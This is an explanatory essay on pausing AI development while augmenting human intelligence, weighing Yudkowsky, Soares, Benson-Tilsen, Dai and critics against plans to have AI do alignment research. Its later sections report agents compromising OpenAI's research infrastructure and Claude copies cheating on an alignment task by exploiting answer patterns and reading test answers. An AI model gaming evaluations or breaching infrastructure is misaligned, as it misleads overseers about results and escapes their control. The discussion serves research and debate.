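# Slowing AI and making people smarter: human intelligence augmentation as a path to a safer future

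## The proposal and the terms it needs

Human intelligence augmentation is any method that makes a person, or a future person, better at solving problems by thinking. Writers on the subject also call it amplification or enhancement. People have wanted it for many reasons, and in the 2020s it also became part of a plan for surviving artificial intelligence (AI). The plan is to stop or slow work on the most powerful AI and use the time to make people smarter, so that they can better decide whether and how to build it.

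The proposal's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a footnote that a reader quotes under *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, both men believe that humanity should first enhance people, perhaps by "uploading" them (running a scanned brain as software), and leave the problem of making powerful AI safe to the smarter people who result, rather than attempt it with people's current abilities. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2025) describes Yudkowsky as treating augmentation as a main way out, or perhaps the main one, assuming the world has already managed a shaky delay in AI development.

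The AI in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the whole range of human mental work, or superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Alignment is the task of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers or humanity want, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition, because engineers can correct a weak system that misbehaves and try again, but they may not get a second attempt with a system that outclasses everyone. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's companion website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares write that alignment looks solvable in principle but is far beyond today's researchers, and that researchers' belief that they have a solution is poor evidence that they do.

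The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the general strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Only the order in which they arrive matters, so a society can hurry the protective technology, hold back the dangerous one, or do both. People who favour augmentation first want smarter humans before superintelligence, while those who favour AI first want developers to build safe AI and leave improving human brains until a friendly superintelligence could help. Calling augmentation "protective" already favours the first group, since smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner.

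### Why the two halves go together

Halting AI without a plan for what comes next only postpones the danger. Treaties weaken, computers get cheaper, and the researchers who return to the problem in thirty years will be about as smart as today's. Benson-Tilsen notes in passing in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that delaying AGI "only helps if you have an out".

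Augmentation without a halt comes too late. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that even if medical advances made some researchers much smarter than Einstein, those researchers probably could not solve alignment quickly under the pressure of an arms race. They hope for a large number of augmented researchers with years or decades to work, and they say outright that this is not a plan for avoiding death in 2028 or 2032.

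The proposal works only if augmented people are ready to act before dangerous AI is expected to arrive, including any delay that governments and companies achieve. Getting ready involves several steps in sequence, so their times add up. Somebody has to develop the method and show that it is safe. If the method works on embryos, the children have to grow up. Then the augmented people have to learn the field and do the research.

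To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose dangerous AI would arrive in 5 years if nobody intervened, a method for embryos takes 10 years to develop, the children need 20 years to reach working age, and their research takes 10 more. The research would finish in 40 years, so AI would have to be delayed by 35. A method that works on adults would remove the 20 years of growing up and reduce the necessary delay to 15 years. But if it gives much smaller gains, the research may take long enough to cancel that advantage, or may never succeed. Nobody knows the real numbers, so each extra year of delay makes it more likely that the condition holds.

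A person can support one half of the proposal without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who support a halt but dislike augmentation to join them on the halt and argue about the rest later. Others want augmentation without a halt, so that people can keep up with the machines. Yudkowsky and Soares call that project doomed in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, also on If Anyone Builds It, arguing that an AI could do whatever a person with a brain implant could do, thousands of times faster. They want smarter humans to solve the problem before a superintelligence exists, and they do not expect those humans to compete with one.

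### What an IQ score measures

Estimates of how much smarter people would have to be are nearly always given in IQ points. An IQ test is a set of varied mental tasks, such as defining words, completing patterns and holding numbers in memory. The publisher gives the test to a sample of the population and rescales the results so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. A score therefore gives a person's standing among other people, not an amount of intelligence, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70.

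The scale is useful because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this shared factor general intelligence. Augmentation has to raise it to help with an unfamiliar problem like alignment. A drug that keeps a tired person alert, or a trick for memorising lists, does not raise it. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, similarly defines intelligence in practical terms, as the ability to solve problems limited by thinking rather than by money or stamina.

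IQ tests don't directly measure creativity, wisdom, taste, judgement or skill at philosophical problems, all of which Benson-Tilsen lists among the abilities people would need to handle AGI. They don't measure honesty or kindness at all. Practice also raises scores on particular tests without improving general thinking, which complicates every experiment that reports a gain. Benson-Tilsen accepts IQ as a "very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy", but calling it sufficient assumes that whatever raises scores also raises the abilities the tests miss.

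IQ scores are designed to follow a bell curve, so the share of people above a high score falls roughly in proportion to e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations (SDs) above the average. Because z is squared, each further SD makes scores rarer by a larger factor than the one before. Scores above +2 SD are about 7 times rarer than scores above +1 SD, and scores above +6 SD are about 290 times rarer than scores above +5 SD.

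| IQ | SDs above average | Share of people above it | Number in a world of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | +1 | 1 in 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 130 | +2 | 1 in 44 | 180 million |
| 145 | +3 | 1 in 740 | 11 million |
| 160 | +4 | 1 in 32,000 | 250,000 |
| 175 | +5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 |
| 190 | +6 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |

The bottom rows are calculated rather than measured. Publishers try their tests on a few thousand people, far too few to include anyone at +5 SD, so "IQ 190" is really a label for how rare someone is. Some of the proposed targets are in this range. Benson-Tilsen's overview sets the goal at many people 7 SDs above the average, a level of about 1 in a trillion, when only roughly 100 billion humans have ever been born. Yudkowsky and Soares set a lower, vaguer target of one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann.

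Benson-Tilsen also supplies the usual cut-offs, and admits that they are arbitrary. Weak augmentation adds less than 1 SD, or 15 points, and strong augmentation adds more than 2.5 SD, or about 38 points, with a medium band in between. (Usage wobbles a little. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* Benson-Tilsen illustrates "strong" with gains of 30 or 50 points, and 30 falls short of the line.)

The gap between weak and strong methods is larger than it looks because the bell curve falls so steeply at high scores. If a random 10% of the population uses a method that adds half an SD, scores of 160 and above become about 7 times as common among the users and about 1.6 times as common in the whole population. If only 1% uses a method that adds 3 SD, users who would have scored 115 reach 160. Scores of 160 and above then become about 5,000 times as common among the users and about 50 times as common in the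 whole population, with a tenth as many users. Both calculations assume that the method helps the smartest users as much as everyone else, which is false for methods that mainly repair deficits, such as catching up on lost sleep.

### The routes

Drugs such as caffeine and prescription stimulants alter the brain's chemistry. Transcranial stimulation applies electric current or magnetic pulses to the brain through the skull. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Genetic methods include embryo selection and germline editing. In embryo selection, parents choose among embryos by polygenic score, a prediction made by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Germline editing changes the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the whole person and their descendants carry the change. Outside tools such as writing, mathematical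 notation and software do part of the brain's work without intervening in the brain itself.

Benson-Tilsen expects strong augmentation to come from germline methods and dismisses drugs, software aids and ordinary BCIs as "weaksauce", though the person who did most to put augmentation on the research agenda would have disagreed.

### Engelbart, Good and Vinge

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute who later became famous for inventing the computer mouse, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) for the US Air Force's research office. He defined his subject as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions, including to problems that had seemed insoluble. He sorted the means of doing this into artifacts, language, methodology and training. He pointed out that someone with every inborn human ability still cannot drive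 through traffic or look up a library book without the culture that teaches these things, and he thought the same was true of harder problems. His main illustration was an architect who designs a building on a computer screen while the machine, his "clerk", redraws the hillside and calculates when glare from a window will blind drivers on the road. Engelbart wanted researchers to pursue the quickest gains first, beginning with tools for computer programmers, and then use those gains to pursue the next ones.

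He also concluded, in conflict with the modern proposal, that a given person's effectiveness has "little likelihood of being intelligence limited" and that better tools and methods could do far more to improve it. This is easy to believe for the architect, but Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen think alignment is a different sort of problem, one on which people with excellent tools still lack the necessary insight. Much of the case for changing brains depends on whether they are right.

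Three years after Engelbart's report, the British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting superintelligence to arrive suddenly. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that is more or less the subject of alignment research.

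In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) brought the two lines of thought together. He quoted Good's passage and listed several ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might appear: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the approach that builds on people and computers working together "Intelligence Amplification", and thought it was very likely a much easier route than pure AI because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He counted ordinary tools as part of this approach, and guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before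 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge did not, however, believe in slowing AI, the other half of today's proposal. He thought the military and economic advantages of automation were so compelling that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also did not want less money for AI research. He saw amplification mainly as another way to reach the same transformation. The idea of holding AI back until people had improved came later, from writers who had grown much more afraid of it.

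### AI in December 2026

AI is now strongest where a computer can check the answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that he found it by working with the company's model, Claude. The proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In programming, Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software by itself, began to get most of his everyday problems right in November 2025, and he describes further jumps since. For METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, Kinniment,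 Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research itself. Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where the work calls for judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America also mentions an earlier, heavily redacted METR study, which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Alignment is also work that nobody can check by machine, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who see no way to tell whether an AI's proposal for solving it is safe.

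## The case for making people smarter while AI is held back

Wei Dai, a computer engineer best known for an early design for digital money, argued for augmentation first in 2011. Dai suspected that building a safe superintelligence takes more intelligence than building an unsafe one. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humanity needs a safe superintelligence sooner or later, because otherwise somebody will eventually build an unsafe one or civilisation will collapse.
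2. Builders below some level of intelligence have almost no chance of making a safe one.
3. A safe superintelligence is at least as hard to build as an unsafe one.
4. People today are, at best, only just smart enough to build an unsafe one.
5. It would be surprising if both jobs needed the same level of intelligence.

If all five are true, people are probably not smart enough to build a safe superintelligence, even with unlimited money, and those who try may build an unsafe one by accident. Dai proposed instead to use cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people at von Neumann's level (an IQ of 180 or more), and to try to delay serious AI work until they had grown up. Dai also expected a failure on this route to do less damage, because augmented people would probably keep some human values even if they took the future in a bad direction.

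Dai guessed that the risk of an accident is highest when AI's builders have some intermediate level of intelligence, because less intelligent builders cannot make anything dangerous and much more intelligent ones know how to avoid the accident. If people are still below that level, a small amount of augmentation would raise the risk, and only a large amount would take them past it.

Premises 4 and 5 are intuitions, as Dai admitted, and several people disputed them. One replied that humans always seem barely smart enough to do a thing when it first becomes possible. Premise 4 is also harder to defend now that AI companies are much closer to superintelligence than anyone was in 2011. If people can build one with ability to spare, they might be able to build a safe one too. But the companies got this far with a method that requires little understanding. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement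 of the institute's views, explains that engineers write a learning procedure, which then produces the AI, so they cannot explain why it makes a given choice. If safety depends on the understanding that this method skips, the gap between the intelligence needed to build a superintelligence and the intelligence needed to build a safe one may be larger than Dai supposed.

Another reply was that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and knowledge accumulates. Humans built windmills and later space shuttles. Dai answered that a population just bright enough to build windmills might never have managed the mathematics for a shuttle. The other side thought it would eventually build one, but much more slowly, as long as it had scientific institutions and did not collapse first. Dai responded to arguments of this kind by setting a horizon of at most 100 years, because over longer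 periods somebody would augment people anyway.

If ordinary researchers could solve alignment during a long enough halt in AI development, augmentation would mainly make the halt shorter. This objection therefore weakens the case for augmentation but strengthens the case for holding AI back.

Others doubted that smarter people would arrive before economic and political pressure had produced an unsafe AI. Dai shared the worry but thought that a project to build safe AI was in a worse position. Safe AI cannot be easier than unsafe AI, so anyone who sets out to build it starts the race behind. The difficulty of making people smarter has no such link to the difficulty of AI, and it could turn out to be lower. (Yudkowsky had earlier argued the opposite, that safe AI should come first.)

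One participant wanted evidence that researchers of von Neumann's calibre would have, say, twice the chance of success. Dai replied only that such people could be expected to notice when an attempt was too risky and look for a less direct route, such as making people smarter still. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a reason to doubt even that, estimating that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter concludes that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. This is fair evidence about people 3 standard deviations above average, though some of them may simply prefer other work. It is much weaker evidence about people 6 or 7 standard deviations above average, because nobody has been able to study many of them.

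### Telling a solution from a mistake

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their own case on judgement. If Anyone Builds It compares today's researchers to alchemists. An alchemist who believed he could turn lead into gold and a nuclear physicist who actually can are in very different states of knowledge. In principle a person should be able to tell which state he is in, but the alchemists reliably could not. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go. This usually does little harm, but a wrong theory of how to align a superintelligence might kill everyone. MIRI argues that many alignment problems do not appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so researchers cannot practise solving them on those systems.

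MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could pick out the solutions that would not kill people. Its organisers would need to recognise the few real experts among many people with strong incentives to oversell their ideas, including to themselves. The experts would then need the authority to reject every proposal, perhaps for years. MIRI's staff can easily imagine the work taking several generations of researchers.

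Many AI researchers hope to have AI solve the alignment problem instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem that the best humans can't is already smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also lack a set of correct answers for training an AI to be good only at alignment, and they have no way to check what it proposes.

They mainly hope that augmented people would be better calibrated, meaning that their confidence would match how often they are right. Their model is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. People a step or two beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting a clever idea to work when it would not. They would still make mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident in a new field.

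Yudkowsky and Soares are right to write "might" throughout this passage, because high intelligence doesn't always prevent mistaken beliefs. Isaac Newton was exceptionally intelligent and still spent years on alchemy. A very smart person can be better at defending a mistaken belief as well as better at testing it. The hope is that the ability to test beliefs eventually outgrows the ability to defend mistaken ones, but there is no evidence yet from people beyond the present range of human intelligence.

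*HIA and X-risk part 1* adds a reason to expect extra brainpower to favour good outcomes. Benson-Tilsen thinks people who want to build a powerful AI of any sort can learn from failed attempts, while people who want a safe one have to think the problem through beforehand, so new ideas are worth more to the second group. Similarly, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but it takes a great deal of knowledge to help the patient by doing so. However, smarter people won't necessarily choose to work on safety, even if they are most needed there.

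Benson-Tilsen also applies the "reversal test", a method from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Few people believe that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI. Unless today's level happens to be the best possible one, which would be a coincidence, making humanity more intelligent should reduce it. Benson-Tilsen calls this a three-line proof but concedes that it isn't one. In the sequel, Benson-Tilsen offers one objection, that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are, which would make the present level special, at least until the institutions caught up.

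### How much the advocates claim

Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is very uncertain whether augmentation would work, and that they are not experts in the relevant biology. But biotechnology researchers have told them of promising near-term approaches, and they want more investment because the payoff could be large. They also want humanity to explore several routes that avoid superintelligent AI, and currently find augmentation the most promising. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky listed it among several long shots, alongside using brain scanners to train people out of rationalising.

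They are much surer that the AI race has to end first, even though AI made specifically for biotechnology might speed up the work. They name Meta AI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that cannot continue to exist.

Benson-Tilsen's 2024 overview of augmentation methods calls creating much smarter people the only way forward for humanity. Its goal is many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 205.

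Benson-Tilsen thinks that people can get safely through the creation of AGI only by solving philosophical problems that no one now alive could solve in the few decades available. On the bell curve, only about eight living people are above +6 standard deviations, so a goal of +7 roughly means people smarter than all of them. Benson-Tilsen stops at +7 because changing the process that creates humans carries many risks, and going further would add to them unnecessarily. The figure isn't derived from the alignment problem itself, so the level needed could be +4, or it could be out of human reach.

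In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen argues that recruiting more researchers of today's ability would help less with alignment than with most technical work. On this view, experiments teach researchers little because most of the important problems would show up only in an actual AGI. Much of the progress consists of learning why whole families of solutions fail, and newcomers have to understand most of those failures before they know where to look. Benson-Tilsen tentatively compares this to P versus NP, an open problem in computer science on which theorists have proved that several natural strategies cannot work. If the comparison is right, a thousand people who each understand half of the constraints cannot replace one person who understands them all. Researchers who run alignment experiments on today's models would dispute that such experiments teach so little.

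A method has to be very strong to bring many people to +7. If a million ordinary people each gained 3 SDs, about 32 of them would pass +7, the ones who would have been above +4 anyway. With a gain of 5 SDs, about 23,000 would. These figures assume that the bell curve still holds that far out. One reader of the overview suggested working in steps, first raising average IQ by 2 SDs and then letting the many smart people this produces find the next improvement. Each step would take years of training, or a generation with methods that work on embryos.

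### Whether augmented people would already be aligned

Nearly all the arguments so far would also support giving the job to a very capable AI, if people could trust one. Augmented humans are the better choice only if their motives are better. Yudkowsky and Soares call humans "pre-aligned" because the smartest people have the same basic concern for others as everyone else, and augmentation would leave their brain structure and emotions much the same. An AI that merely learned to sound human could be very different inside. They also stress that augmented people would gain only a modest amount of intelligence compared with a superintelligence. These researchers would need to be smart enough to design a safe superintelligence, but they wouldn't have to become superintelligent themselves and stay sane in the process.

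*Superintelligence 14*, a guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, covers the same general method of starting from a mind that already has human motives instead of designing good motives from scratch. Its example is a brain running as software, which would probably have human desires "at least at the start".

How long those desires would last depends on the method. Benson-Tilsen's overview rates the danger of value drift, a gradual change in what a person cares about, much higher for such software brains than for biological methods. Engineers would copy what they could and fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work. The deeper brain structures that matter most for values are also more varied than the cortex, and so harder to model. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose suggestions for enhancing people have included uploading.

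*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* gives the more general argument for biological methods. If a mind's values depend fairly smoothly on how the mind is made, and people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values, then slightly modified people who grow up in slightly modified societies should too. An AI differs from today's people much more, so the argument gives less reason to expect good values from it. The argument is sound for small changes, but whether +7 SD is small depends on what one measures. Such a person might carry only ordinary human gene variants, but in a combination that has never occurred before.

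In the same 2023 interview, Yudkowsky discussed a plan to breed people for kindness and warned that selecting for one trait brings others along with it. He said that people who were nicer than anyone before them would be outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and odd things would happen to them. The warning seems to apply to people who were smarter than anyone before them, too.

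Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, rejects the idea that humans are aligned by default. People want status, power and pleasure, intelligent sociopaths plan elaborate betrayals, and power tends to corrupt even decent people. Developers can read much of an AI's reasoning, return it to an earlier version, retrain it and run many experiments on copies, but they can do none of this with a person. Developers can also copy an aligned AI exactly, whereas each augmented person is a new individual who might turn out badly. Millidge asks what society would do if 10% of augmented people turned out to be brilliant sociopaths with a plan to take over. Developers would shut down or retrain an AI like that, and most people would not mind.

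Millidge also argues that people learn their morals largely from culture and language rather than inheriting them biologically, and that an AI trained on text can learn them too. Much of what people do inherit, in Millidge's view, is selfish. Human values also change over time. Many past societies would be appalled by present ones, and Millidge sees no reason why augmented people's values would stop changing. Someone could define whatever augmented people come to believe as right, but could then do the same for an AI's beliefs.

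Part of this criticism is aimed at a different plan from the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Millidge imagines embryo factories that produce 10 million people a year, at about $100,000 each, with IQs that might pass 300. Yudkowsky and Soares envision a much smaller group and a much smaller gain. Millidge also describes AI systems as things people fully understand, which is hard to reconcile with MIRI's account of how engineers make them. The comparison still shows a real tradeoff, because humans begin closer to the right values but developers have far better tools for correcting an AI. Which option someone prefers will depend on whether they expect those tools to keep working against a superintelligence.

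*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* bases its reply more on society than on individual virtue. Augmented children would grow up in many families, schools and countries, so no single laboratory would control them. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, and laws protecting ordinary people from them would extend existing ones. Change would come slowly enough for governments to follow. One reader adds that a few psychopaths would be tolerable, because the other augmented people could deal with them.

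The same piece also describes a scenario in which augmented people form their own state, make the rest of the world uninhabitable and kill everybody else. It says that this would be very bad, but that it would still be a human future, which counts for a good deal. Most people who hear that augmented humans "share our values" probably take it to mean that they themselves would be safe. Shared ancestry and a similar brain do not guarantee that, as the history of human wars shows.

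### Slow enhancement, visible altruism and good institutions

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people have a weaker form of the alignment problem. Anyone who delegates a job faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which the people doing the work have their own interests and often know more about it than the person who assigned it. This matters far more when the job is to create a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, if their intelligence rises only slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. They also call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab.

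The first two conditions fit adults better than embryos. Nobody can observe an embryo's altruism, and a person born at +7 SD never passes through the intermediate stages at which others could check for changes. Yet Benson-Tilsen expects strong augmentation to come from germline methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write of a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses". With such methods, the check has to come later, when somebody decides which of the children, once grown, may work on superintelligence. Augmenting people "slowly" would then have to mean raising intelligence in small steps from one generation to the next, which would require a longer halt to AI development.

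Visible altruism is also weaker evidence than it sounds. MIRI argues that good behaviour in tests cannot show that an AI is safe, just as a candidate's use of power in a board game, when they know people are watching, reveals nothing about how they would use real power. Augmented candidates would be better than anyone at passing such tests. But examiners know far more about people than about AIs, and they could look at decades of a candidate's conduct in situations that nobody had arranged as a test. That would make a good choice more likely, though the evidence would still not be conclusive.

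An institution could limit the damage by dividing authority, so that no small group could build anything alone. But ordinary people would have to design it, and their successors would have to understand the work well enough to enforce the rules. Benson-Tilsen worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that augmented people would strain every such safeguard. Society might be worse at teaching them its values, at noticing when they lied or fooled themselves, and at punishing them. A large first cohort might form a close community with shared blind spots and persuade everyone else to trust it too much. Benson-Tilsen compares people who gain capability without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength.

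Benson-Tilsen's solution to this in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is wide access, rather than choosing recipients for their good character, which seems both unworkable and ethically fraught. If only a few people have a powerful technology, unscrupulous people may capture it, or those who have it may become unscrupulous. Wide access would also make the decent majority better at restraining the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on a carefully governed team, while Benson-Tilsen would rely on a large augmented public. That public could watch such a team, but it would also include people who wanted to build AI themselves.

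## The case for building safe AI first, and for slowing AI without enhancement

Yudkowsky once argued in detail against pursuing augmentation first. In a chapter he drafted in 2006 for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) expected AI to arrive before any method that could make people much smarter. He worried that researchers who waited for such a method would wait too long.

### The bird and the 747

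He began with a deliberately extreme plan in which someone scans a human brain neuron by neuron, runs the scan on a computer and upgrades it until it is superintelligent. Faithfully imitating such a messy organ takes far more computing power than the organ itself has. The scanner would also have given researchers years of detailed pictures of working neural circuits. To upgrade the scan, they would have to know how the brain's parts produce intelligence. People with that much computing power and knowledge could probably have built an AI already, so the AI would come first.

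Yudkowsky compared the plan to enlarging a bird until it is the size of a Boeing 747. Even though the bird already flies, nobody can enlarge it successfully without learning aerodynamics, and anyone who has learned aerodynamics will find it easier to build the aeroplane. At the end of the chapter, he predicted that people would choose the AI route.

Yudkowsky also thought enhancement was dangerous in itself. The brain didn't evolve to be modified by engineers, and a change in the balance of its chemical signals can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. The further an augmented mind moved from the normal human range, the greater the risk of insanity. An evil augmented human might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI. He saw a real advantage in starting with a kind human, who already has the whole complicated set of human moral feelings, but engineers could give an AI layers of precaution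 and wide safety margins that no brain has.

Milder methods were safer, but he doubted they would help. A drug that raises an average person to IQ 140 doesn't produce anyone smarter than Einstein. The same effort might achieve more if it went into finding an extremely smart person to work on the problem.

Yudkowsky also feared that augmentation would take too long, because biology would be slow, regulators would refuse to allow experiments on people, and augmented geniuses would still need years to learn their field. He therefore kept working on safe AI rather than leave it to augmented people who might do it better. He reasoned that this work would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than augmentation, and that waiting could be fatal if AI turned out to be easier. Dai later disputed that the work would do no harm. He argued that if unsafe AI is about as hard as augmentation and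 safe AI is much harder, people who attempt safe AI take effort away from augmentation and may help unsafe AI arrive first.

Yudkowsky has been right so far that AI would come before major human enhancement. AI now helps to prove famous conjectures, while nobody has made a person much smarter. But he also wrote that people must first understand intelligence, so that engineers could create AI as "the exact application of an exact art". Companies instead train systems whose workings they cannot explain, which makes it hard to design in the safety margins he was counting on.

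The comparison also fits genetic methods poorly. A clinic can choose among embryos by knowing which gene variants correlate with higher test scores, without a theory of how the brain thinks, just as farmers bred larger chickens long before anyone understood the biology of growth.

### How Yudkowsky came to favour augmentation

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls spending several years as an "accelerationist" who hoped to create AI as quickly as possible, before he recognised that alignment would not happen automatically. By 2006 he wanted safe AI to be built before any other kind. He had considered working on human enhancement at the start of his career but decided against it, mainly because he didn't expect it in time. He was not very confident in that choice, and wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found an augmentation method that was easier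 and safer than AI and strong enough to matter.

Since then he has become much more pessimistic about what people can do with their present abilities. The 2006 draft ends with the hope that "mere fallible humans" could build a friendly AI. In a 2023 interview he said that nobody would solve alignment in a few years, and that he hoped enhancement would work instead, though he doubted there would be time for genetically engineered people. In an online exchange with other researchers, he advised humanity to back off and augment people rather than back off and look for a clever theory. When asked how the augmented people would solve the problem, Yudkowsky replied that any group that still needed his hints should augment further. One participant objected that no science has made newcomers work out its foundations, and that many physicists who could never have derived quantum mechanics did useful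 work once they had learned it.

Yudkowsky's attitude to a halt has also changed. In 2006 he thought that a small group could speed up a good technology, that slowing a dangerous one took a large political movement, and that stopping one tended to require everyone's agreement, which he considered impossible. He and Soares now make shutting down the AI companies the first step. This makes the old argument against waiting much weaker, because waiting for augmentation is fatal only if somebody else keeps building AI in the meantime. Anyone who still thinks a halt is impossible has as much reason to work directly on safe AI as Yudkowsky had in 2006.

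### Letting AI do the alignment research

The plan to build safe AI first now includes a step that was missing from Yudkowsky's chapter. AI systems do much of the safety research, and each generation helps people align the next, slightly more capable one. This is faster than human enhancement because automated researchers already exist in some form, companies can run thousands of copies, and they don't need years to grow up as enhanced children would.

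OpenAI (2026) announced in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. OpenAI aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, and points out that such a system could also do alignment research.

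People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports newer figures from the company. By November, the company's agents were completing without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

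OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to safely reach an aligned AI that fully improves itself. In July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a training service. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules in an essay published alongside the September announcement. So one of the plan's leaders also thinks it needs more time.

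In April, Anthropic tested automated alignment research directly by giving its model Claude a small-scale version of the problem that people would face with a superintelligence (*Automated Alignment Researchers*, 2026). A weak AI model teaches a stronger one, and the researcher has to find a training method that brings out the student's full ability despite the teacher's limits. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude, which worked on their own and shared a forum, reached 0.97 in five more days, but the gain disappeared in production.

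Some of the copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, which bypassed the teacher. Another ran code against the tests to read off the answers. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. People understood this task well enough to recognise when it was being done the wrong way.

In August, Anthropic described agents built on a newer Claude that repair one fault in a model at a time, such as deceiving users or being vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The researchers chose these faults partly because public benchmarks measure them. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated research can be dangerous where human judges may miss its errors. They consider their own task comparatively safe because a benchmark measures whether a repair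 worked. This is a sensible place to start, but an AI that passes a test for deception may still deceive people in situations the test leaves out. The researchers also contrast their task with harder ones, such as supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. In its summary of the work, Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging".

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that no chain of AIs aligning AIs can work. He imagines a fern that wants to control General Motors. A first-grader agrees to look after the fern and writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step may seem to work, but General Motors will do what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders happen to care about ferns.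 The analogy depends on nobody in the chain being able to check the person above them. Supporters of building safe AI first think that a slightly weaker AI, with human help, can check a slightly stronger one. The April experiment was a limited test of a related idea.

When Yudkowsky advised people to back off and augment, one critic called this the AI companies' plan with humans in place of AI, and a worse plan because society accepts much tighter control over machines than over people. Another participant answered that biologists would have to add intelligence to humans who presumably had decent motives already, whereas computer scientists would have to add decent motives to AI systems that already had the intelligence. Much of the disagreement about building safe AI first is over which of these is easier, and whether anyone could tell that an AI's motives were really there.

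### A proof and an alignment plan

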